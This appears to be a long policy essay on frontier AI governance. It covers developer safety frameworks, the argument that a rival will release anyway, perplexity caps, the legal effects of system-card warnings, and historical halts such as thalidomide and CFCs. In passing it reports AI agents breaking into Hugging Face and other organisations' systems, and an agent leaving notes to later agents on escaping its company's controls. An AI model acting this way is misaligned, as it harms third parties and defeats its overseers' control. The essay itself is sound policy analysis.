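OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, although the company had begun to rewrite it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as the one California's SB 53 requires, does not mention competitors in its section on accepting risk.

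Google's first framework, from May 2024, had no such clause either. In the February 2025 version, Google said that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Google removed that line in September 2025 but still allowed itself to lower the security of a model that is no more capable than less protected public ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, lists "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" among the factors in deciding whether to release a model that criminals could misuse. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. However, Google uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, to decide whether a model has reached a misuse threshold.

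Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover a rival passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

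Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further and dropped the promise to stop training unilaterally. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of those industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

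Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, also makes the argument harder to use. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's risk report. When the industry's overall risk is high, the company must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

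Anthropic does promise restraint in some situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their protection. Those promises suit the second version of the two-developer game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

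### Models that anyone can download

The argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, because no order can recall the copies. If the open model gives good advice on writing malware, a filter on a closed model does little to stop anyone who can run the open one. Microsoft's framework counts open-weight models as part of what is already available. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice seems to let a developer consider what is already available when deciding how well to protect its weights from theft, but is less clear about other safeguards.

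Running a strong open model takes hardware and some skill, so a novice who uses a famous chatbot may not switch to one if the chatbot is blocked. Releasing an open model is also a larger decision because the developer can never take the ability back. The developer may argue that the model adds little to what a search engine or a closed model offers, but every later developer can then make the same argument against a weaker baseline. An honest estimate of the model's marginal risk would include the safeguards that other companies drop because of it.

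Supporters of open models reply that downloadable weights let outside researchers study a model and spare businesses from depending on a few companies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked critics to compare these models' risk with that of existing technology, and found that research was not yet good enough to do so. Without better evidence, the outcome again depends on who has the burden of proof.

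### Replies to the argument

One reply is to judge a rule covering all releases instead of each release alone, because officials who wait until each model is ready can always say that it adds little. In the ten-release example, blocking any one model prevents 0.09 percentage points of risk, while a limit announced before the first release would have kept the total risk under 0.5%.

Governments can also impose the same requirements on every developer, which removes the disadvantage of holding back alone. The EU's AI Act applies to every company that sells a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. But a rule cannot cover a rival that sells only elsewhere, and this is the basis of Washington's concern about China. The concern is strongest for abilities that a foreign government would use against the country that held back, and weaker for a chatbot that helps domestic criminals,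 if they cannot easily get the foreign model.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court rejected a similar excuse. Two tugboats had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. The owners could point out that few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held them liable, writing that an entire industry may be slow to adopt useful devices and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

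If a court followed Hand's reasoning, a developer that left out a cheap, effective filter could not defend itself by showing that its rivals had none either. But radios were available in 1928, whereas no test that verifies alignment is available to developers. The precedent would therefore better support a claim that a developer omitted a safeguard than a claim that it released a model without proof of alignment. It also concerns compensation after a loss and gives nobody the power to stop a release.

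Williams and colleagues add an analogy from asbestos. A worker spends time in five mines, and exposure in any two would be enough to cause the cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, yet some courts would hold all five operators liable. A developer that adopts a safeguard and then drops it because a rival has none may be in an especially weak position, since adopting the safeguard showed that it foresaw the danger.

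### The November 2026 proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers solve the problem by agreement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

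A limit needs a unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity earlier that month. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, called the loss, which here is about 2.1. Lower numbers mean better prediction and generally a more capable model. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

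Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, a later training stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

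In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

A shared limit addresses the objection that a rival will release anyway, but only for developers that join and comply. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Each would have a reason to decide it had reached the milestone, as in the first version of the two-developer game. Outsiders would need a way to check both the perplexity figure and the milestone, and the milestone would be much harder to check.

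### Why the argument mostly fails for alignment

Blocking one model can be pointless against criminals, because they can try a rival's model instead. But a misaligned model can cause harm without a criminal directing it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model entered three other organisations' systems. Stopping either company's tests would have prevented the intrusions by that company's models, whatever the other company did.

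Suppose a rival's model has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe by itself, and a new model has an independent probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Subtracting *q*, the risk that exists already, leaves the marginal risk of the new model:

*M* = *p*(1 − *q*).

If the new model and the rival's model each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the new one adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, so blocking it avoids nearly all of its 1% risk. Ten such models would have a combined risk of about 9.6%. The claim that a block changes nothing would require *q* to be close to 1, meaning that the rival's model was already almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

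The risks may not be independent. If developers train their models in similar ways, the models may share the same faults, and a second model would add less risk than the formula implies. But Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might make things worse by exchanging code or amplifying one another's behaviour. Google's framework makes the same distinction between the two dangers. It considers competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy a model that poses a misuse risk, but not one that poses a misalignment risk.

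Anthropic has a better argument for releasing a model whose alignment it cannot verify. If a careful developer stops, its customers may move to a careless one, and the careful developer may no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Suppose a model's risk is proportional to its use, and everyone uses a rival's model with a 2% chance of catastrophe. If a new model with a 1% chance won half of the users, its release would cut the overall risk to about 1.5%.

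That calculation works only if the new model is the safer one. No accepted test can show which of two models is better aligned, and every developer can sincerely believe its own is.

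## How routine risk disclosure can protect the discloser

If an unverified model harms somebody, that person may sue its developer, and both sides can use the system card. The developer can argue that the card warned people, while the person suing can argue that it shows the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway. American courts have heard similar arguments for decades in cases about company reports, medicines and consumer goods. A warning often shifts responsibility to whoever received it, but within limits that matter for AI.

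### Warnings to investors

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that can protect companies from private lawsuits over their predictions. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors cannot win such a suit if the company labels the prediction as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could change the result. If a carmaker forecasts record sales but warns that its only battery supplier might fail, and the supplier then fails, shareholders cannot win damages over the forecast. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has held that a company with adequate warnings keeps this protection even if its executives privately doubted the forecast.

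The warning has to be specific, because courts do not treat stock phrases as meaningful. The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would therefore not protect the documents in which OpenAI or Anthropic first offered shares to the public, but judges have developed a similar doctrine that can.

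Warning about a risk also gives little protection to a company that hides a problem that has already occurred. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). In spring 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its Google+ social network had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users over three years. Its legal staff warned in a memo that disclosure would bring immediate attention from regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which described what could happen if its security failed.

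The judges held that investors could plausibly call this misleading, because Alphabet knew that the risk had already materialised. The court rejected Alphabet's defence that it had fixed the fault before filing the reports, partly because Google's business depends on trust and Google could not tell how much damage the fault had done. The ruling only let the case proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A few months earlier, the same court had ruled for Tesla over its production warnings, because Tesla had acknowledged that it was already having such problems.

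The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023). Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit* (2023) quotes the judges' view that calling such a risk "purely hypothetical" could mislead investors even before anyone knew how much harm would follow.

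Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court. Its lawyer argued that a risk disclosure is meant to warn investors of what may happen, according to Rev's transcript, *Facebook and Cambridge Analytica Hearing*. The justices dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's rule still applies in California, where most of the leading AI developers are based. By contrast, the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, took the view in 2015 that a warning about future harm generally gives investors no information about the present.

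Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to consider a disclaimer that the risks they list may already have happened. An investor cannot tell from that disclaimer whether any of them has.

Companies now routinely disclose AI risks in these reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Microsoft's annual report that July warned that problems in developing and using AI "may result in" liability or damage to its reputation. After the break-ins of 2026, a publicly traded developer whose agents had entered other companies' systems would be close to Alphabet's position if it told investors only that this might happen.

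Risk disclosures are harder to word when they concern alignment. "Our models may not behave as intended" describes a possible future event, while "we cannot verify that our models are aligned" describes a present limitation. If a company put the first sentence in its annual report and the second in a system card, shareholders could point to the difference. The company could reply that the system card was public, so investors already knew about the limitation.

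### Warnings to doctors

A company that sells a prescription drug generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. Courts call the doctor a learned intermediary because the doctor is trained to weigh a drug's dangers against a particular patient's needs. If the manufacturer warned adequately about liver damage and the doctor prescribed the drug without checking the patient's liver, the patient's claim is mainly against the doctor. For the most serious dangers, the FDA can require a boxed warning at the top of the label.

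In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered whether an FDA-approved label protected the manufacturer from liability. Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by IV push, an injection directly into a vein. Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm.

The label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery. Levine argued that Wyeth should have told clinicians not to use IV push at all, since a slower drip was much safer. A jury agreed and awarded her about $7 million. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its wording, but the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. The Court held that Wyeth remained responsible for its label, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission and Wyeth had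 not shown that the agency would have refused.

No federal agency approves AI models, so their developers cannot even make the argument that failed for Wyeth. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on a developer's model does resemble the doctor, since it is a trained buyer. If the developer had warned it about invented citations, the developer could argue that checking them was the hospital's job. That argument is much less convincing when a teenager uses a free chatbot with no professional in between. Even a hospital's engineers could not judge whether a model is aligned, since the developer itself does not know.

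### Warnings on products

Cigarette packets have carried a federal warning since 1966. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three tobacco companies before she died of lung cancer in 1984. The jury found her 80% responsible for her illness, but awarded her husband $400,000 because of promises in Liggett's advertising.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court partly accepted the cigarette companies' argument that the federal warning label barred all of Rose Cipollone's claims. In 1969 Congress had prohibited states from imposing their own smoking-and-health requirements on cigarette advertising. The Court held that this ruled out claims that later advertisements should have contained stronger warnings, but not claims that a company had lied or broken an express promise.

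Congress could do something similar for AI. Several proposals there would require developers to publish safety frameworks and would also override state laws. Depending on the wording, a developer that published the required documents might be able to defeat a state claim that it should have disclosed more.

Product law used to give more protection to companies that warned of risks. An influential legal guide of 1965 suggested that a product was not defective if it was safe when people followed the warning, but its successor, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. In a Texas case decided the same year, a tyre exploded after a mechanic mounted it on a wheel half an inch too large, despite a label on the tyre warning against this. The Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design existed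 and competitors were already using it.

### How people respond to warnings

A warning can also change how its author behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who admitted a conflict of interest. Their experiment, also described in Cain's dissertation of the same title, used 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Advisers examined the jars closely and wrote a suggestion for the estimator.

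Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the groups with this conflict, estimators saw a note about it in large type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Adviser's pay | Adviser's private estimate | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess | Estimator's average error |
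|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| Rewards high guesses, hidden | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| Rewards high guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, while those who had disclosed it suggested about $7 more. Estimators trusted the disclosed advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra bias, so their errors grew. Estimators also earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

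The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel that misleading someone is fairer once that person has been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

The students generally undervalued the jars, so some inflated advice pushed their guesses towards the truth. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested about $255,000.

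Three later experiments, reviewed in Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), found instead that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that advisers in these studies often gave advice they knew to be false, and that listeners could easily find out, whereas a biased adviser in real life can usually claim an honest mistake. Cain is defending his own result, but other researchers have also found harm. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports from another coin-jar experiment that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers care about their reputations, and that it may be unnecessary when they compete for clients.

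None of these experiments tested AI developers, and writing a system card is different from advising a stranger about a jar of coins. But the dispute over honest mistakes suggests that disclosure should work best where others can check the claims. If a developer exaggerates the strength of its filters, somebody may publish a jailbreak within weeks. No accepted test can show that a developer has exaggerated its confidence that a model is aligned, so it has more room to present a weak case generously and point to the caveats.

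Readers also respond weakly to general warnings. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from a person trying to push the students' answers up or down, and others read a vaguer notice like the ones companies use. None of the warnings significantly reduced the figure's influence.

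Repetition weakens warnings further. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts. But when Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013, they found that people clicked through only about a quarter of Chrome's alerts about malware and phishing, compared with 70% of its alerts about insecure connections. A warning probably stays effective longer if it is rare and usually right.

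The phrase "we cannot rule this out" is becoming easy to ignore, like the alerts that doctors override. Anthropic gives all its strongest models the same cautious treatment, so officials can no longer use the phrase to identify which model deserves a closer look. A number that varies between system cards would be more useful.

### The system card as a defence

A system card would help a developer most against a customer who had read it. A bank that lost money because its coding agent deleted files might struggle to win a lawsuit against the developer if the card described that behaviour and the contract referred to the card. But few members of the public read system cards. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, objecting in the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) that advertisements for ChatGPT do not mention that it can be wrong. The state could accept that OpenAI disclosed this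 elsewhere and still argue that buyers saw only the advertisements.

A developer's warning to its customers does not shift responsibility to third parties. Hugging Face did not agree to let OpenAI's agents break into its systems, and a warning in a system card could not have made the break-in Hugging Face's fault.

The rule about safer designs also limits the defence, but claimants must usually show that a reasonable alternative existed. That is easier when a developer left out an available filter, like the radios missing from the tugboats, than when it lacked proof of alignment. A claimant harmed by a misaligned model would therefore do better to challenge the precautions around the model than the lack of proof.

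Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have tested its agents without a route to the internet. OpenAI has since adopted that precaution for training its frontier models. Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant cannot use a company's later adoption of a precaution to prove negligence, but can use it to show that the precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

A developer may also argue that a chatbot is not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against Character.AI go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The case involved a 14-year-old boy who had used the company's chatbot before his suicide.

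### The system card as evidence of knowledge

To prove negligence, a claimant usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. Companies seldom volunteer evidence of this, but a system card may provide it in writing. Courts generally allow a party's own statements to be used as evidence against it.

An admission can also increase the damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, not compensate the victim, and in California they require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. In a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous and Ford could have improved it cheaply. An AI developer could be in a similar position if its tests found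 a weakness and it released the model without making an affordable repair.

Officials are already using OpenAI's statements this way. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a letter to OpenAI from several states about the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws and demanded that it preserve its records, including an agent's reported notes to later agents on how to escape the company's controls.

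On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The suits also raise the danger of agents committing computer crimes and cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. An honest system card could hurt OpenAI in such a case, because it might show that the company knew about a danger while its marketing reassured parents.

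A vague admission of risk proves less about what a developer knew. Florida's lawyers quote a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe out humanity without meaning to. The post shows that he took extinction seriously, but he wrote it seven years before ChatGPT existed, and the complaint is mostly about suicides, violence and bad medical advice. OpenAI makes a related argument in a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Internal reports of similar conversations might refute this, but a public statement that chatbots can be misused would not.

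A developer that writes "we cannot rule it out" admits more than a general fear but less than knowledge of a fault. A claimant could argue that the developer has identified the danger and should take proportionate precautions. The developer could reply that it recorded its uncertainty and added safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and that this is the opposite of conscious disregard. Its position would be much worse if it had published the same sentence and done nothing else.

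### When a warning pays

Whether publishing a warning lowers a developer's legal costs depends largely on who gets hurt. If a model's failures lead to $400 million in claims and, without a warning, each claimant has a 50% chance of winning, the expected cost is $200 million.

Now suppose the developer publishes a detailed warning. Customers' chance of winning falls to 20%, because they accepted the risk. Strangers' chance rises to 60%, because the warning shows that the developer foresaw the harm. Strangers also have a 10% chance of receiving punitive damages of three times their claims, which adds 30% of those claims to the expected cost. If customers hold a share *c* of the claims, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

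400 × [0.2*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)] = 400 × (0.9 − 0.7*c*).

| Customers' share of the claims | Expected cost without a warning | Expected cost with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | $80 million |
| 57% | $200 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $220 million |
| 0% | $200 million | $360 million |

With these invented figures, the warning saves the developer money only if customers hold more than about 57% of the claims. It would probably lower the developer's costs from bad tax advice, which mostly harms users, but would raise them if an agent escaped a test and mostly harmed strangers. A developer concerned only with lawsuits would therefore warn freely about mistakes and say as little as possible about alignment.

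Some developers do publish a great deal about alignment, which suggests that lawsuits are not their only concern. But as cases accumulate, their lawyers will have more reason to recommend vaguer wording, especially for anything beyond what state laws require developers to publish. A legislature could reduce this pressure by barring claimants from using a candid safety report to seek punitive damages, while still letting them use the underlying test results. Victims would then lose some of their best evidence.

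Besides awarding money, courts can order companies to change what they do. Florida has asked for an injunction against practices it considers deceptive and an order ending what it calls a public nuisance. If it wins, a judge could require changes to a product already on sale without needing a statute written for AI. But Florida's case relies on deaths and injuries that it says have already happened. A state with only a developer's admission and no victim would have much less evidence to present.

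## When governments halted a technology before harm was proven

Governments have sometimes halted a technology before anyone could show that it had hurt people. They withheld approval from a drug, genetically modified (GM) crops and nuclear reactors. They used research funding to control two kinds of risky biological research, and banned a chemical used in about a billion American spray cans a year.

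### A drug, crops and reactors that needed approval

In September 1960 the American company Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had sold widely in Europe since about 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She recalled in an account the FDA published that her supervisors expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

Merrell had to show that thalidomide was safe, but the FDA had only 60 days to object before approval became automatic. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, therefore had to name specific faults in the application before each deadline, though she did not have to show that the drug was dangerous.

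| Date | What the FDA knew |
|---|---|
| September 1960 | The application had about 30 doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than studies. Animals tolerated large doses but absorbed the drug poorly, so their tolerance proved little. |
| Early 1961 | A letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked long use to peripheral neuritis, a painful and possibly permanent nerve condition. |
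| September 1961 | Merrell had no data on women who took the drug throughout pregnancy. |
| November 30, 1961 | Merrell reported that the German maker was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects. |
| April 1962 | A heart specialist who had visited Germany showed Kelsey photographs and case histories that settled the question. |

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market for more than a year before she heard of any birth defects. She suspected that a drug that damaged adults' nerves within months might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine, and wrote this in a memo of September 26, 1961, quoted in KevinMD's *how one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). But she described her objections as "really on theoretical grounds", and the news from Germany surprised her. Merrell's representative had argued that so many people took the drug that somebody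 would have noticed any harm in pregnancy. German doctors had noticed an increase in deformed babies but had not yet connected it with the drug.

Merrell withdrew its application to sell thalidomide in the United States in March 1962. By then it had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, because a company could test a drug on people without first showing the FDA that this was safe. The FDA eventually identified about 17 affected births in the United States and traced roughly half of them to pills from overseas. Congress changed the law that year to require evidence of safety before human trials. A rule that covered only the public release of AI models would still let developers test them on people beforehand without showing that this was safe.

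The European Union also required approval for GM crops, and in 1998 it stopped granting any. Governments were unsure about long-term effects on health and the environment, and some wanted stricter labelling rules first. Seed companies had to show that their products were safe, and the EU's own scientists had accepted the evidence for several of them. The EU never formally adopted a halt, but five member states, the European Commission or both still kept applications from reaching a decision, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law.

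The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's delays in approving genetically modified (GM) products. In September 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also found that several countries had banned EU-approved crops without a proper risk assessment. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* notes that the panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and that the EU had already resumed approvals in 2004.

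The ruling shows that putting the burden of proof on companies does not let a government delay a decision indefinitely. The EU argued that precaution justified waiting when scientists questioned the original assessments. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, think the panel could have been more sensitive to this kind of disagreement. They also note that the companies held much of the evidence about risk and that the panel could not summon them as witnesses. Officials who want to check an AI developer's claims face a similar problem unless they have legal access to its models.

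This burden of proof is most settled in nuclear power. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant in an American licensing hearing normally has to prove its case. A reactor may not operate without "reasonable assurance" that it will not endanger the public. It is uncertain how a particular design will behave in a rare accident, and the regulator can withhold the licence.

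In a 1961 U.S. Supreme Court case, three unions challenged a permit to build an experimental reactor about 35 miles from Detroit. The company could build the reactor but could not run it until the final design gave reasonable assurance of safety. The Court upheld the permit. The reactor later got its licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, without harming the public. The licensing rule is still in force, and newer rules for advanced reactors keep the same test.

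Separate permits for building and operating work for a reactor because it is harmless until it is fueled. An AI model can do damage during training, so a similar system would have to start with a permit to train.

### Two pauses in biology

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance, though nobody knew how likely that was. In July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The request had no legal force, and nobody had to prove that the experiments were safe or dangerous. All researchers complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

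The pause ended after seven months. About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then wrote guidelines and made them a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. The guidelines were still in force in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

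The government itself started the next pause on October 17, 2014, when the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters of this "gain-of-function" research thought it would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics thought a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and two recent mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories had made that easier to believe. Neither side could show how large the benefit or the risk was.

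During the pause, researchers could get funding only if the head of the funding agency judged their work urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted eight criteria for funding. One required researchers to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that a question can be so specific that only the dangerous experiment will answer it, so the researcher will always pass (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

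### A ban on spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases that pushed deodorant and hair spray out of the can. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks rays that cause skin cancer. The National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in 1976, but nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

Manufacturers did not need permission to sell CFCs, so the government had to justify a ban. Its case relied partly on the new Toxic Substances Control Act, which let the Environmental Protection Agency act against an unreasonable risk before anyone was harmed. Three agencies ordered the ban in March 1978, and it took effect in stages from October. Asthma inhalers and a few other essential products were exempt.

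The ban on CFC aerosols was cheap. In a 1977 announcement carried by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, officials estimated that the aerosol industry would lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. They expected consumers to save $58 million to $240 million a year because sprays without CFCs usually cost 8 to 19 cents less. Many manufacturers had already switched. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), emissions from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

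The government treated the same gases very differently in refrigerators and air conditioners, where replacements were harder to find. In 1977 officials promised to propose rules for these uses in 1978. In November 1979 a second Academy report put the expected loss of ozone at 16.5%, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but the United States set no binding limit on CFCs as coolants until after the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, in 1987. The evidence of danger was the same for hair spray and refrigerators, so the price of substitutes probably explains much of the difference.

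### What the cases share

| Case | Existing approval gate | Few actors | Funder's leverage | Available substitutes | Scientists asking for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| GM crops in the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Gain-of-function research | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
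| CFC aerosols | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Only a few companies or laboratories had to stop in each of the six cases. For example, five American companies made all the country's bulk CFCs. People also usually had alternatives, such as older sleeping pills, ordinary maize or coal power.

In every case except CFCs, officials controlled an approval or a grant that the developer needed. They could withhold it because the evidence was incomplete, without first showing that the technology was dangerous. For CFCs, they had to build a case for a ban, and they finished it only where the replacement was cheap. A request from scientists helped in biology but was unnecessary elsewhere. Kelsey refused thalidomide although Merrell had brought in its own researchers to argue against her.

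We cannot conclude from six halts that these factors cause halts, because the factors may also be common among technologies that nobody stopped. Leaded petrol, for example, had few producers, some scientists wanted it banned, and alcohol could also stop engines from knocking, but there was no approval gate. In 1925, after workers making the lead additive had died, its manufacturer suspended sales while a committee appointed by the US surgeon general studied the danger to the public. The committee found no good grounds for prohibition. Sales resumed in 1926, and the United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996. The comparison supports the idea that a gate matters more than a small number of producers.

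### How frontier AI compares

Neither the United States nor Britain requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier AI model. The EU can restrict a model, but it doesn't require approval before launch either. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" would create such a requirement, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 order in effect improvised one for Anthropic. Officials who test models under the voluntary American framework have a deadline, as Frances Kelsey did when she reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, but Kelsey could stop the clock by declaring the application incomplete.

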